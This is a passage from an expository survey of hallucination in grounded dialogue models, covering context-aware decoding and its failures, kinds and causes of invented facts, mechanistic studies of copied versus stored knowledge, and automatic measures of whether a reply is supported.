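| Boosting, context-aware | 66.9 | 73.1% | 34.9% |
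| Boosting, token-aware | 55.3 | 73.4% | 32.4% |

Boosting works well when the source and the model's stored knowledge agree, but much worse when they conflict. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to boosting strengthening the source without suppressing the stored answer. Their main comparisons leave out ordinary decoding, so they show which method is better but not how much any of them improves on it.

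Three experts rated outputs for 200 examples on a scale of 1 to 5. Token-aware boosting scored 4.31 for faithfulness, compared with 3.82 for CAD and 4.03 for AdaCAD, and all three scored between 4.15 and 4.21 for fluency. But token-aware boosting depends heavily on the part that measures closeness in meaning. When Zhang and colleagues removed that part, ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, fell from 35.8 to 4.5.

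Boosting also doesn't distinguish the right source word from a wrong one. If the facts name a film's writer and its director, both names may get a boost, so the method does little to prevent an intrinsic hallucination that swaps them.

### When the adjustment spoils a good answer

CAD favours tokens that were unlikely without the text, so it gives no boost to a correct answer that the model would have predicted anyway. Suppose Fitzpatrick has a probability of 0.90 both with and without the fact, while the title "Crescendo" rises from 0.002 to 0.05 because it appears in the fact. At α = 1, Fitzpatrick scores 0.90 and "Crescendo" scores 1.25, so the reply becomes "The author is Crescendo". Nandwani and colleagues' restriction to the nucleus would prevent this error at p = 0.9, because the nucleus would contain only Fitzpatrick.

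Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice" and asked who plays the character. The model answered correctly with ordinary sampling, but with CAD it answered "Zooey Rice". Across six models, CAD raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the models' stored knowledge and lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages.

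Their own method compares the full prompt with two altered prompts, one with an unrelated passage and one that tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. Setting the strength of each comparison separately gave gains of 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but generation took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) uses a switch instead. If the predictions with and without the text are similar, and the one without it is confident, the program takes the token from that one. Otherwise it uses the prediction with the text, and applies a CAD-style adjustment only if the prediction is still uncertain. In one example, the question is who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage confirms the model's correct answer, Michael Gambon. The switch kept that answer, but CAD changed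 it to Richard Harris, the first actor.

CAD can also damage the form of a reply. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B's exact-match accuracy on questions with correct passages fell from 31.6% to 14.8% with CAD. The adjustment applies to the end marker as well as to names, so it can change when a reply stops. As its strength increased, Llama-3 kept copying from the passage after giving the answer, Qwen2.5 cut "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral produced rows of underscores. Exact match counts a correct answer with extra words as wrong, so the fall partly reflects length rather than lost knowledge.

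The older models that Shi and colleagues tested mostly improved with correct passages, perhaps because they made less use of the text to begin with. Even in these tests, FLAN-T5, which had already trained on those questions, lost 1.5 to 3 points.

### When the snippet is wrong

If the supplied fact were "Crescendo, written by, John Green", context-aware decoding would push the model towards a faithful but false reply.

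Jiang and colleagues tested this situation with questions that each model could answer correctly without help, paired with passages containing a wrong answer. For example, the models answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but "Lyon" when given a passage that named Lyon as the capital. With greedy decoding, the four base models gave the correct answer only 1.0% to 5.3% of the time, so they already followed the passage almost completely. With CAD, all four scored below 1%.

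Their alternative compares the model's confidence with and without the passage at each token, and moves towards the more confident prediction. This raised accuracy, but only to between 15.8% and 33.3%. Confidence is a poor guide to truth here because a clearly written false passage can make a model very confident.

A true passage can also mislead the model if it doesn't answer the question. Tao and Agrawal asked when the United States normalised relations with China. Their model had learned the correct date, 1 January 1979, but the passage mentioned only an announcement in 1978. With the passage, both ordinary decoding and CAD gave 1978. Lee and colleagues advise developers to check passages from sources they don't control before using a method that makes the model follow those passages more closely.

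## The kinds of fact the model invents, and what causes each

When GPT-2 names the wrong author of *Crescendo*, the name may come from an unlucky sample, from the model's stored knowledge or from an error in the snippet. The user sees the same wrong name in all three cases, but each cause needs a different fix. Greedy search prevents only the sampling error, and making the model follow its snippet more closely makes it more likely to copy an error from the snippet. A developer therefore needs to know which kinds of error a system makes and what causes each.

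### Six kinds of invented fact

*Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023) found that the most common kind of invented fact in GPT-2's replies about films and books is a wrong name of the right type, such as Steven Spielberg where the supplied facts name Christopher Nolan. In another example, GPT-2 claimed that Roald Dahl wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. The two supplied facts named only one book, *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, but the reply listed two. The error probably arose because the words after "He also wrote" have to be a title, and GPT-2's stored knowledge makes titles by other famous British authors likely.

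A reply can also contain the right names but get the relation between them wrong. In an example from Dziri, Milton and colleagues, a user praises Rachel McAdams's role in *Mean Girls*, and the snippet identifies Mark Waters as the film's director. DoHA, the BART model with separate attention to the document, answered that "she was better than Mark Waters!", which wrongly implies that Waters was in the cast. The model probably copied his name without the words that give his role.

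Sometimes the model adds a detail that isn't in its source text but may well be true. The human writers do this too. One CMU-DoG writer, who had a section about Mark Zuckerberg's time at Harvard, said of *The Social Network* that "It even has Justin Timberlake in it", which is true but isn't in the section. In the surfing conversation that Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues edited for FaithDial, the snippet says that suitable waves occur mainly in the ocean, and the wizard changed this to the Pacific Ocean. A model trained on such replies learns to add cast members and place names, which it has to take from stored knowledge.

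Invented personal experience is easy to recognise. One GPT-2 reply claimed 15 years of photography and called cinematography "another title I'm currently in school for". The model is probably imitating the human replies, where personal disclosure makes up more than half of the unsupported content.

A blend joins parts of two entities or two sources into one claim. Das and colleagues showed annotators one such reply, from a conversation about the Indian cricketer Gautam Gambhir. The speaker admits to knowing nothing about him, says they prefer tennis, and then names Gambhir as one of their favourite players. The supplied facts connect him to the tennis player Venus Williams only because both are athletes, and the reply combines her sport with his name. Systems that retrieve several documents also make this kind of error.

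Finally, the model may copy an error from a wrong snippet, as when it says that Gouda is named after a Belgian city. The reply is faithful to the snippet, so the error comes from the source or from whatever selected it.

### Three tests for telling them apart

A developer can investigate an invented word by changing one thing at a time. The simplest change is to remove the snippet, keep the conversation and the reply up to that word, and compare the word's probability before and after:

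log P(w | snippet, history, reply so far) − log P(w | history, reply so far)

Suppose "Belgian" has a probability of 0.90 with the snippet and 0.01 without it. The difference in natural log probability is 4.5, so the word almost certainly came from the snippet. If "1725" has a probability of 0.04 with the snippet and 0.05 without it, the difference is −0.2, and the year came from somewhere else. Repeating the test with an unrelated snippet is a useful check, because a fine-tuned model rarely sees an input with no snippet.

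The second test changes the snippet, for example by replacing one name with another of the same type, and checks whether the reply changes to match. The third test uses greedy decoding from the same point. If the wrong word disappears, it was one of the model's less likely choices and was selected by sampling.

The table gives the results that each likely cause predicts. They are expectations, not measurements.

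| Kind of error | Snippet removed | Snippet altered | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name of the right type | Similar wrong names stay likely | The reply ignores the new name | Often corrects it, unless the wrong name ranks first |
| Right names, wrong relation | The names become unlikely | The new name appears in the same wrong role | Often leaves it |
| Added detail | The detail stays likely | The detail stays | May leave it or produce a vaguer reply |
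| Invented personal experience | It stays likely | Only the topic changes | Often leaves it |
| Blend | Removing either source breaks it up | Only one half changes | Uncertain |
| Error copied from the snippet | The error becomes unlikely | The error changes with the snippet | Leaves it |

Altering the snippet is the best way to determine whether the model supplied a wrong name itself or copied it. A blend and a wrong relation are harder to tell apart because both use material from the input. If there are two sources, removing them one at a time helps. Checking whether an added detail is true requires an outside source, not just these tests.

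### Eight categories of wrong name

For replies based on a knowledge graph, Das and colleagues subdivided extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations by where a wrong name comes from and how closely it resembles the right one. A "soft" error is similar to the expected name and a "hard" error is not, though an extrinsic hard error still has the same type, such as one person for another. A "grouped" error has a different type from the same broad group, such as a company for a person. A "repetitive" error reuses a name from earlier in the conversation. A "history-corrupted" error appears to result from an invented name in an earlier turn.

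To find out how often these errors occur, Das and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on OpenDialKG and collected 200 replies with each of four decoding methods. Two crowdworkers judged each reply, and a graduate student checked their work. After these checks, Das and colleagues rejected 21% of the annotations as poor. Agreement on the rest was 0.74 (Krippendorff's alpha). In the examples below, the user has asked who directed *The Dark Knight*, and the right answer is Christopher Nolan. The last column gives the average across the four decoding methods.

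| Category | Wrong answer | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Steven Spielberg | 12.5% |
| Extrinsic-hard | Joe Biden | 6.4% |
| Extrinsic-grouped | Warner Bros. | 1.0% |
| Extrinsic, history-corrupted | An outside name, after an earlier invented one | 2.5% |
| Intrinsic-soft | *The Dark Knight Rises* | 0.9% |
| Intrinsic-hard | United States of America | 1.0% |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | *Batman Begins* | 1.7% |
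| Intrinsic, history-corrupted | A name from the graph, after an earlier invented one | 1.5% |
| All hallucinations | | 27.5% |

Extrinsic-soft errors make up 45% of the total. When GPT-2 gets a name wrong, it usually produces a plausible one, the kind of error users are least likely to notice. Das and colleagues describe intrinsic-hard errors as the rarest, but intrinsic-soft errors are slightly rarer in their averages. The two differ by less than one reply in 800, so the order of the rare categories means little.

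Human annotation was expensive and error-prone, so Das and colleagues also built a set of artificial errors called FADE. They started from 77,430 OpenDialKG examples and replaced names in the replies automatically. For an extrinsic error, the program did the following:

1. It identified the type of the name, such as person or place.
2. It searched the other names of that type, treating all the facts about each one as a short document.
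3. It took the name whose facts best matched those of the original for a soft error, and the worst match for a hard one. For a grouped error, it searched a different type from the same group.
4. It rejected any name that appeared in the conversation or one step away in the graph.

For an intrinsic error, the program instead ranked the facts directly connected to the original name by combining word matching with similarity between GPT-2's vectors. It then took a subject or object from the best or worst match. For a history-corrupted error, it also altered at least half of the most recent turns. Each category contains between about 8,500 and 22,900 altered replies.

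Das and colleagues then trained detectors based on BERT and two similar encoders, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each received up to four turns of conversation, the supplied facts and the reply. One version judged the whole reply, and another marked the invented words. The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which for a classifier combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors it flags. For whole replies, F1 was between 87 and 91 for seven of the eight categories but only 75 for extrinsic-soft, the most common error.

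They also tested the detectors on 500 replies that people had checked. The best FADE detector scored 94.0, compared with 83.8 for one trained on the simpler swaps from Neural Path Hunter and 22.1 for one trained on FaithDial. But 300 of the 500 replies came from FADE's own test data, where the errors were made by the same program that made the detector's training errors, so 94.0 probably overstates its performance on real replies. On FaithDial, the best FADE detector scored 71.4, while a model trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, scored 81.6. Detecting swapped names is evidently a different problem from detecting the opinions and loosely related remarks that dominate Wizard of Wikipedia.

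### Extra facts in the training replies

Das and colleagues' categories describe the errors without explaining them. Dziri, Milton and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 hallucinates more than the human writers do, suggested four causes within the models:

- training that forces the model to give probability to every reply in noisy data
- exposure bias, in which early mistakes lead to later ones
- decoding methods that sample less likely words
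- biases learned in pre-training

They left all four untested. The data audit itself suggested a fifth cause, that the model imitates human replies containing extra facts.

Imitation of the human replies in the training data is the cause with the strongest support. In OpenDialKG, Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of the human replies mention names that neither the conversation nor the surrounding part of the graph supports. A model trained on these replies learns to often include names from elsewhere, which fits the finding that most errors are extrinsic. FaithDial comes closest to testing this directly. Training T5 on its edited replies removed more than half of the model's hallucinations, but not all.

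Imitation explains some kinds of invented fact better than others. In the audit by Dziri, Milton and colleagues, the GPT-2 with control codes hallucinated mainly by making objective claims, rather than personal disclosures. Its training discourages first-person pronouns, so training can apparently suppress invented experience while leaving added facts in place.

The usual loss explains why even a small share of bad replies matters. Suppose that in 95 of 100 similar training examples the next word comes from the snippet, and in the other five it doesn't. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05:

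−0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.199

If the model gave the supported word a probability of 0.999 instead, its average loss would rise:

−0.95 log 0.999 − 0.05 log 0.001 = 0.346

The loss therefore penalises the more faithful model. If the choices are independent, plain sampling would put at least one unsupported word in 40% of replies with ten such choices. Greedy search would avoid these words, because the supported word is always the most likely.

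This argument explains how a model reproduces the errors in its data, but not why GPT-2 produced more of them. Dziri, Milton and colleagues suggest that patterns of hallucination are easier to learn than entailment. That is plausible because a remark such as "I love that film" suits almost any snippet, while a faithful reply has to use the snippet it was given.

FaithDial changes only the data, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. A cleaner test would keep the original replies and use a loss that gives less weight to unusual ones. Dropping bad examples is a cruder alternative, and Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues warn that it can break up a conversation or remove whole dialogues.

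### Errors that feed on earlier errors

During training, GPT-2 predicts each word from the human writer's earlier words, but when it generates a reply, it predicts from its own. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A wrong word can put the model in a situation it didn't meet in training, where further mistakes are more likely. In the Gouda reply, for example, once the model has written "monks", a founding date becomes a natural continuation.

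The best evidence comes from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested models on three datasets, including texts from subject areas that differed from the training data. They compared ordinary training with minimum risk training, which uses the model's own output. It minimises

Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

where x is the source text, y is the human translation, ỹ runs over a set of candidate translations, and Δ measures how far a candidate differs from the human version. The model thus learns from sequences that include its own mistakes. Wang and Sennrich found that this reduced hallucination, and concluded that exposure bias was partly to blame. They suggest that the model comes to rely too heavily on the words it has already generated, and found that the problem is worse on unfamiliar subjects.

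Another way to expose a model to imperfect text takes less computation. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes replacing 10% of the words with random ones during training. Replacing words in the translation being generated gives the model practice at continuing from wrong words.

The evidence is weaker in dialogue. The two history-corrupted categories account for about 14% of the hallucinations that Das and colleagues counted, but these categories rely on annotators' judgment that an earlier invented name influenced the reply. Nobody corrected the earlier name to see whether the later error went away. A developer could run the same test within a single reply by replacing "monks" with a supported word and measuring whether the probability of "1725" falls.

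An early mistake doesn't always lead to more. GPT-2 wrongly agreed that George Foreman had invented his grill, then named the right inventor in the same sentence.

### A fact in the input against a remembered one

What GPT-2 learned in training may also override the snippet, which would explain why it gets names wrong even when the right one is in the input. Researchers have examined this conflict inside GPT-2 by giving it false statements that contradict facts it learned.

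Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts of this form:

Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

When a prompt contains a false statement, the model can repeat "Google" from the prompt or produce "Apple" from stored knowledge. The false statement stands in for the snippet that a dialogue model is given. Across 10,000 prompts, the smallest GPT-2 gave the word from the prompt a higher probability than the stored answer in 96% of cases. So when a reply repeats the wording of its input, GPT-2 nearly always copies the stated fact too, which is how an error in a snippet reaches the user.

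To trace the competition, Ortu and colleagues used the fact that each Transformer layer adds to a running vector at every position:

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here l is the number of the layer, aˡ is the output of its attention heads, and mˡ is the output of its feed-forward network. GPT-2 turns the final vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Applying the same conversion to the output of a single layer or head estimates how much that part raises or lowers the scores of "Google" and "Apple". This technique, called the logit lens, can give misleading estimates in the early layers.

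The estimates were close to zero in layers 0 to 4. In the later layers, attention contributed more than the feed-forward networks, and a few heads accounted for most of attention's contribution. Several heads, including heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, favoured the copied word. Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution against it.

These two heads support the stored answer, "Apple", by attending to "Google" in the prompt and lowering its score. They don't raise the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues disabled both heads, the share of stored answers fell from 4.1% to 0.7%. When they instead multiplied the attention from the last token to the false word by five in both heads, the share rose from 4% to 50%. This changed only two of the 33,264 attention values that GPT-2 computes for such a prompt.

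The models also gave the stored word more often when the two words were more similar. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, gave it almost 45% of the time for the most similar pairs. That may help explain why soft errors are so common in dialogue, although Ortu and colleagues didn't test dialogue.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) ended their prompts with a question instead of repeating the sentence. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and tested all four sizes of GPT-2 and several Pythia models.

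Fame strongly affected the models' answers. The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models gave its real capital. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital if that city was well known. Pythia's training text is public, so the counts are exact for Pythia but only approximate for GPT-2. Larger models gave the stored answer more often, starting with the best-known countries.

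In Pythia-1.4B, Yu and colleagues found one head that promoted the stored capital, which they call a memory head. They reversed and reduced its output by multiplying it by −0.7. The model's answers then changed as follows:

| | City from the prompt | Real capital |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 26% | 43% |
| After the change | 86% | 4% |

Making the model use its stored knowledge was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of answers that gave the real capital to only about 50%. GPT-2 XL also had a memory head, in layer 35.

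The change also affected the wording of the answers. Before it, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of" and the country's name, as the false statement does. Afterwards, 57,440 did, and 92% of these gave the false city. Part of the effect may therefore come from making the model repeat the whole false statement.

The words that the memory head promotes most strongly are largely geographical, such as "Italian", "Naples" and "Athens", and the head does not detect truth. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on COUNTERFACT, the broader collection of facts from which Ortu and colleagues built their prompts, the model gave fewer answers of either kind and more that were neither.

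GPT-2 also doesn't have wholly separate parts for copying and remembering. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined how the smallest GPT-2 recalls capitals when the prompt contains no false statement. Head 8 in layer 9 carries the country's name to the end of the prompt and can itself convert a country into its capital. Head 0 in layer 10 also carries the name, but it can't make the conversion and is active in tasks that depend only on the prompt. Ortu and colleagues found that this second head is one of those that promote the copied word, so weakening it to prevent copying could also damage recall.

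### How much depends on the wording

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a flaw in the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model knew, but GPT-2's most likely answer was correct for just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia's for 9,137. When a model doesn't know the fact, the false statement has little to compete with. Dotsinski and colleagues built a cleaner set of 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 and confirmed most of the findings. The stored answer won 5% of the time on this set.

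They then replaced the repeated sentence with a question:

Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:

| GPT-2 small | Stored answer | Word from the prompt | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence, two heads strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question, two heads strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

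The first and third rows have no answers in the last column because Dotsinski and colleagues kept only prompts that produced one of the two expected words.

When asked a question, GPT-2 gave the stored answer half the time, without any change to its internals. Conversation looks more like this than like the repeated sentence, because the user asks something and the system is supposed to reword the snippet. GPT-2 may therefore use stored knowledge more when it paraphrases than when it copies. However, the result applies to facts that GPT-2 has stored, and many Wikipedia snippets are about things it has never learned.

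The bottom row also matters for invented names. When the two heads were strengthened, the model almost never answered with the word from the prompt, but about a third of its answers were neither of the expected words. This fits Ortu and colleagues' finding that the heads work by suppressing the copied word. Lowering one name's score doesn't ensure that the model picks the right name.

The opening word also affected how often GPT-2 gave the stored answer. With the repeated sentence, it did so 1.9% of the time after "Review" and 6.4% after "Assess". The rate after "Fact Check" was 3.4%, lower than with the original "Redefine", even though "Fact Check" asks GPT-2 to check the claim.

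The result also depended on the topic. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many asked who makes a product such as the Honda Aviator or Microsoft Office 2007, where GPT-2 can take the correct answer from the product's name. Strengthening the two heads made the stored answer win in those two categories and in one on internet and telecoms, but the false word still won most of the time in every other category. The rise from 4% to 50% is therefore weak evidence about questions on other topics, such as films or politics.

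These experiments show that stored knowledge can override the input in GPT-2, and that the outcome depends on the wording, the topic and how well the model knows the fact. However, they used GPT-2 without fine-tuning it for dialogue, and the input was a single short statement instead of a snippet and several turns of conversation. Nobody has measured what share of the wrong names in dialogue comes from stored knowledge overriding the input. The closest indication is that soft errors predominate, but imitation could also explain that.

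### The same conflict in larger models

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model with about 65 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. It gave the stored answer to 15% of the repeated-sentence prompts. Using the logit lens, they found only one head that strongly favoured the copied word. Disabling it, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the stored answer, raised the share of stored answers only to 22%. They could not tell whether the choice between the two answers depends on more heads in Llama or the logit lens misses the important ones. They expect the same difficulty with newer and larger models.

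Size alone doesn't determine whether a model gives its stored answer or the one in the prompt. Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer in 30% of Ortu and colleagues' prompts, compared with 4% for GPT-2, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that larger models rely more on stored knowledge. But Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger than Pythia, gave the stored answer less often, although on a different selection of prompts. The base models that Jiang and colleagues tested also stopped giving nearly all their correct stored answers when a passage contradicted them. For these models, a wrong snippet is a greater danger than an ignored one, at least when the passage states its answer plainly.

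Following a passage is a different skill from resolving a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on questions from five datasets. Each question came with a passage containing the evidence, and another language model judged whether the passage supported the answer. Qwen3-1.7B gave supported answers 90.1% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 81.3%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 66.2% of the time, 20 points below the 7-billion version. The larger models followed the passage more closely here but less closely in the capitals test, probably because these passages were not altered to contradict what the models had learned.

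The intermediate steps were much less faithful than the answers. On questions about news articles, 67.4% of the small DeepSeek model's answers were supported, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning had no unsupported sentences. Some of those sentences had little to do with the answer, so Nie and colleagues also looked only at the steps that mattered most, and the share without unsupported sentences rose to 39.1%. They suggest that a model can reach a supported answer after unsupported reasoning by using stored knowledge or a shortcut.

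To test whether the unsupported steps mattered, Nie and colleagues took cases with a correct answer and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on those steps. The small DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These rates are high partly because the researchers generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors. Even so, a supported answer to one question did not mean that the model had understood the passage well enough to answer the next.

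## Measuring whether a reply is supported

Most of the hallucination rates so far come from people who read replies one at a time. This is slow, so developers also use automatic scores, which a program can calculate for thousands of replies. The simplest scores count the words a reply shares with its snippet.

### Counting shared words

Suppose a user asks whether the director of *Mean Girls* also wrote the film, and the model receives this snippet: "Mark Waters directed Mean Girls but did not write the script." Rashkin and colleagues use lexical precision to estimate how much a reply adds to its evidence:

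lexical precision = words in the reply that also appear in the snippet / all words in the reply

Shuster and colleagues introduced Knowledge F1, which is the usual word-overlap F1 measured against the gold knowledge instead of the human reply. It therefore also depends on how much of that knowledge the reply uses:

Knowledge F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the gold knowledge)

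The snippet has 11 words, and in this example it is also the gold knowledge. These are the scores of four possible replies:

| Reply | Shared words | Lexical precision | Knowledge F1 | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, Waters was its director, but the screenplay was by someone else. | 3 of 12 | 0.25 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Mark Waters directed Mean Girls but did not write the script. | 11 of 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
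| John Waters directed Mean Girls but did not write the script. | 10 of 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | No |
| Mark Waters directed Mean Girls but did write the script. | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | No |

Both measures rank the paraphrase last, although it is the most natural answer. The wrong name lowers the scores by only 0.09, as much as changing "script" to "screenplay" would. Lexical precision misses the dropped "not" because it checks only the words in the reply. Knowledge F1 falls slightly, but it would fall just as much if the reply left out "the". Both measures ignore word order, so "Mean Girls directed Mark Waters" would also have a precision of 1.00.

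Knowledge F1 depends heavily on the length of the snippet. A 15-word reply to a typical 215-word passage from CMU-DoG can score at most 13 out of 100 (30/230), even if it copies every word from the passage. Shuster and colleagues measured 35.9 for the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia and 5.2 for those in CMU-DoG. A higher score is not always better. BART scored 61.2 on Wizard of Wikipedia when it received the gold knowledge sentence, so it reused much more of that sentence than people did.

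The measure also gives a low score to an accurate paraphrase of any other sentence, even though several sentences usually suit a turn.

Common words inflate any such count. For example, two of the paraphrase's three matches are "but" and "the". Shuster and colleagues therefore also report Rare F1, which compares a reply with the human reply but counts only the less frequent words.

Despite these faults, word counts can agree well with human judgments. Rashkin and colleagues had three people rate 100 replies from each of six systems on a scale of 1 to 5, and then correlated the ratings with four automatic measures:

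| Measure | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical precision | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Share of the snippet's words that the reply uses | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Absence of first-person pronouns | 0.53 | −0.03 |

Lexical precision probably did so well because the replies came from Wizard of Wikipedia, where unsupported content is often opinions and personal remarks. These add new words, which lower the score. I expect a weaker correlation on OpenDialKG, where GPT-2's typical error is one wrong name.

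The evidence for Knowledge F1 is more mixed. Shuster and colleagues found that it matched human ratings better than word overlap with the reference reply did. But when they improved the document ranking in one of their systems, Knowledge F1 on unseen topics rose from 20.8 to 24.3, while the share of replies with false content rose from 17.0% to 20.9%. With 100 replies per system, the increase in false content could be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the replies became more accurate.

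### A definition of support

Measures that compare meaning need a definition of support that different people can apply in the same way. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* proposes a scheme called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*" is true.

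This test needs a complete statement, and conversational replies are often incomplete. In the paper's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The annotator must first work out the full meaning, which linguists call the explicature: George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Adding only his name is not enough, because his age depends on the date. A source that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the full statement, even if the number 25 does not appear in it.

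Annotators therefore first decide whether they can understand the reply in its conversation and, if they can, then decide whether the source supports it. They can still disagree about how much inference to allow. One invented example in the paper gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to check is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the annotator has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the cinema version.

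AIS deliberately leaves out whether the statement is true, so developers have to assess the quality of the source separately.

### Entailment and question answering

An entailment classifier is the most direct way to automate this test. It takes the snippet and the reply and predicts whether the snippet entails the reply, contradicts it or does neither. Rashkin and colleagues used RoBERTa, trained on the MNLI sentence pairs, and combined the last two outcomes into a single "not entailed" category. In principle, such a classifier can catch both the John Waters error and the missing "not", since each changes the meaning of the sentence.

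An entailment classifier classified 23% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia as entailed by their evidence, close to the 24.1% that linguists found in the data audit. But the two methods could still disagree about individual replies. A strict classifier will also reject harmless remarks such as "Sorry to hear that".

Question-answering checks break the comparison into smaller parts. FeQA does this for summaries, and Q² for grounded dialogue. Q² works roughly as follows:

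1. A program picks a piece of information in the reply, such as "John Waters".
2. A question-generation model writes a question with that answer: "Who directed Mean Girls?"
3. A question-answering model looks for the answer in the snippet and finds "Mark Waters".
4. The program compares the two answers and averages the results over all the questions.

One version of Q² compares the answers by word overlap. "John Waters" and "Mark Waters" share one word of two, so the wrong director's name scores 0.5. The other version compares the answers with an entailment model, which should give a lower score. Both versions may miss a dropped "not". If the question is "What did Mark Waters write?", a model that only extracts phrases may answer "the script" whether the text says he wrote the script or did not write it.

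Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, cite evidence that FeQA agrees with human judgments of summaries better than word overlap does. For dialogue, the FaithDial results allow a rough check of Q². When T5 was trained on FaithDial instead of Wizard of Wikipedia, the share of replies that people marked as hallucinated fell by 32.6 points, but Q² with the entailment step rose only from 75.2 to 79.5. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues suggest that Q² handles partial hallucinations poorly. Averaging would explain this, because one invented fact among four lowers the score only to 0.75.

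Q² still ranked systems fairly well. Across the seven T5 systems with both a Q² score and a human-rated hallucination rate, the two correlate at −0.91. Much of that correlation comes from the wide gap between the systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and those trained on FaithDial, so it is little evidence that Q² can detect smaller differences.

### Testing the measures on BEGIN

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues built BEGIN to test automatic measures on replies that dialogue models actually produce. They trained GPT-2, T5, DoHA and a T5 with control codes on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, and collected 12,288 replies. Three annotators labelled each reply as fully attributable, not attributable or generic, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, and the researchers used the majority label. The researchers had also tried to divide the unattributable replies into contradictions, related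 but unsupported statements and off-topic remarks, but stopped because the boundaries were too hard to define.

About 70% of the replies were not attributable. In one example, the snippet described the five boroughs of New York City, and GPT-2 replied that New York State has "over 46,000 large metropolitan areas".

They tested eight measures, including word overlap, similarity between sentence vectors, Q² and entailment classifiers. All eight relied partly on cues that don't determine whether a reply is supported. The measures tended to reject supported replies that used new wording and accept unsupported replies that reused the snippet's words, as in the *Mean Girls* example. They also did worse with long snippets.

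A critic trained on dialogue might do better. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues trained one on about 34,000 labelled replies from the FaithDial project, a dataset they call FaithCritic. They compared it with the same RoBERTa model trained on other data:

| Training data | Accuracy on BEGIN | Accuracy on FaithCritic's test set |
|---|---|---|
| DECODE (contradictions in dialogue) | 58.8% | 38.5% |
| DNLI (dialogue entailment) | 59.8% | 30.9% |
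| MNLI (general sentence pairs) | 61.1% | 81.6% |
| FaithCritic | 71.6% | 86.5% |

FaithCritic has a clear lead, but its score of 71.6% is not high. A program that labeled every reply in BEGIN unfaithful would be correct about 70% of the time, depending on how it treated the generic replies. However, the paper's abstract calls these results F1 scores. If they are, this comparison does not apply.

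The critic's estimates can also be far from the human ones. These are the shares of T5's replies that each marked as hallucinated:

| T5's training data | Test set | Critic | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, with control codes | FaithDial | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| FaithDial, with an extra loss against hallucination | FaithDial | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| Topical-Chat | Topical-Chat | 95.0% | 71.4% |
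| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 95.5% | 68.4% |
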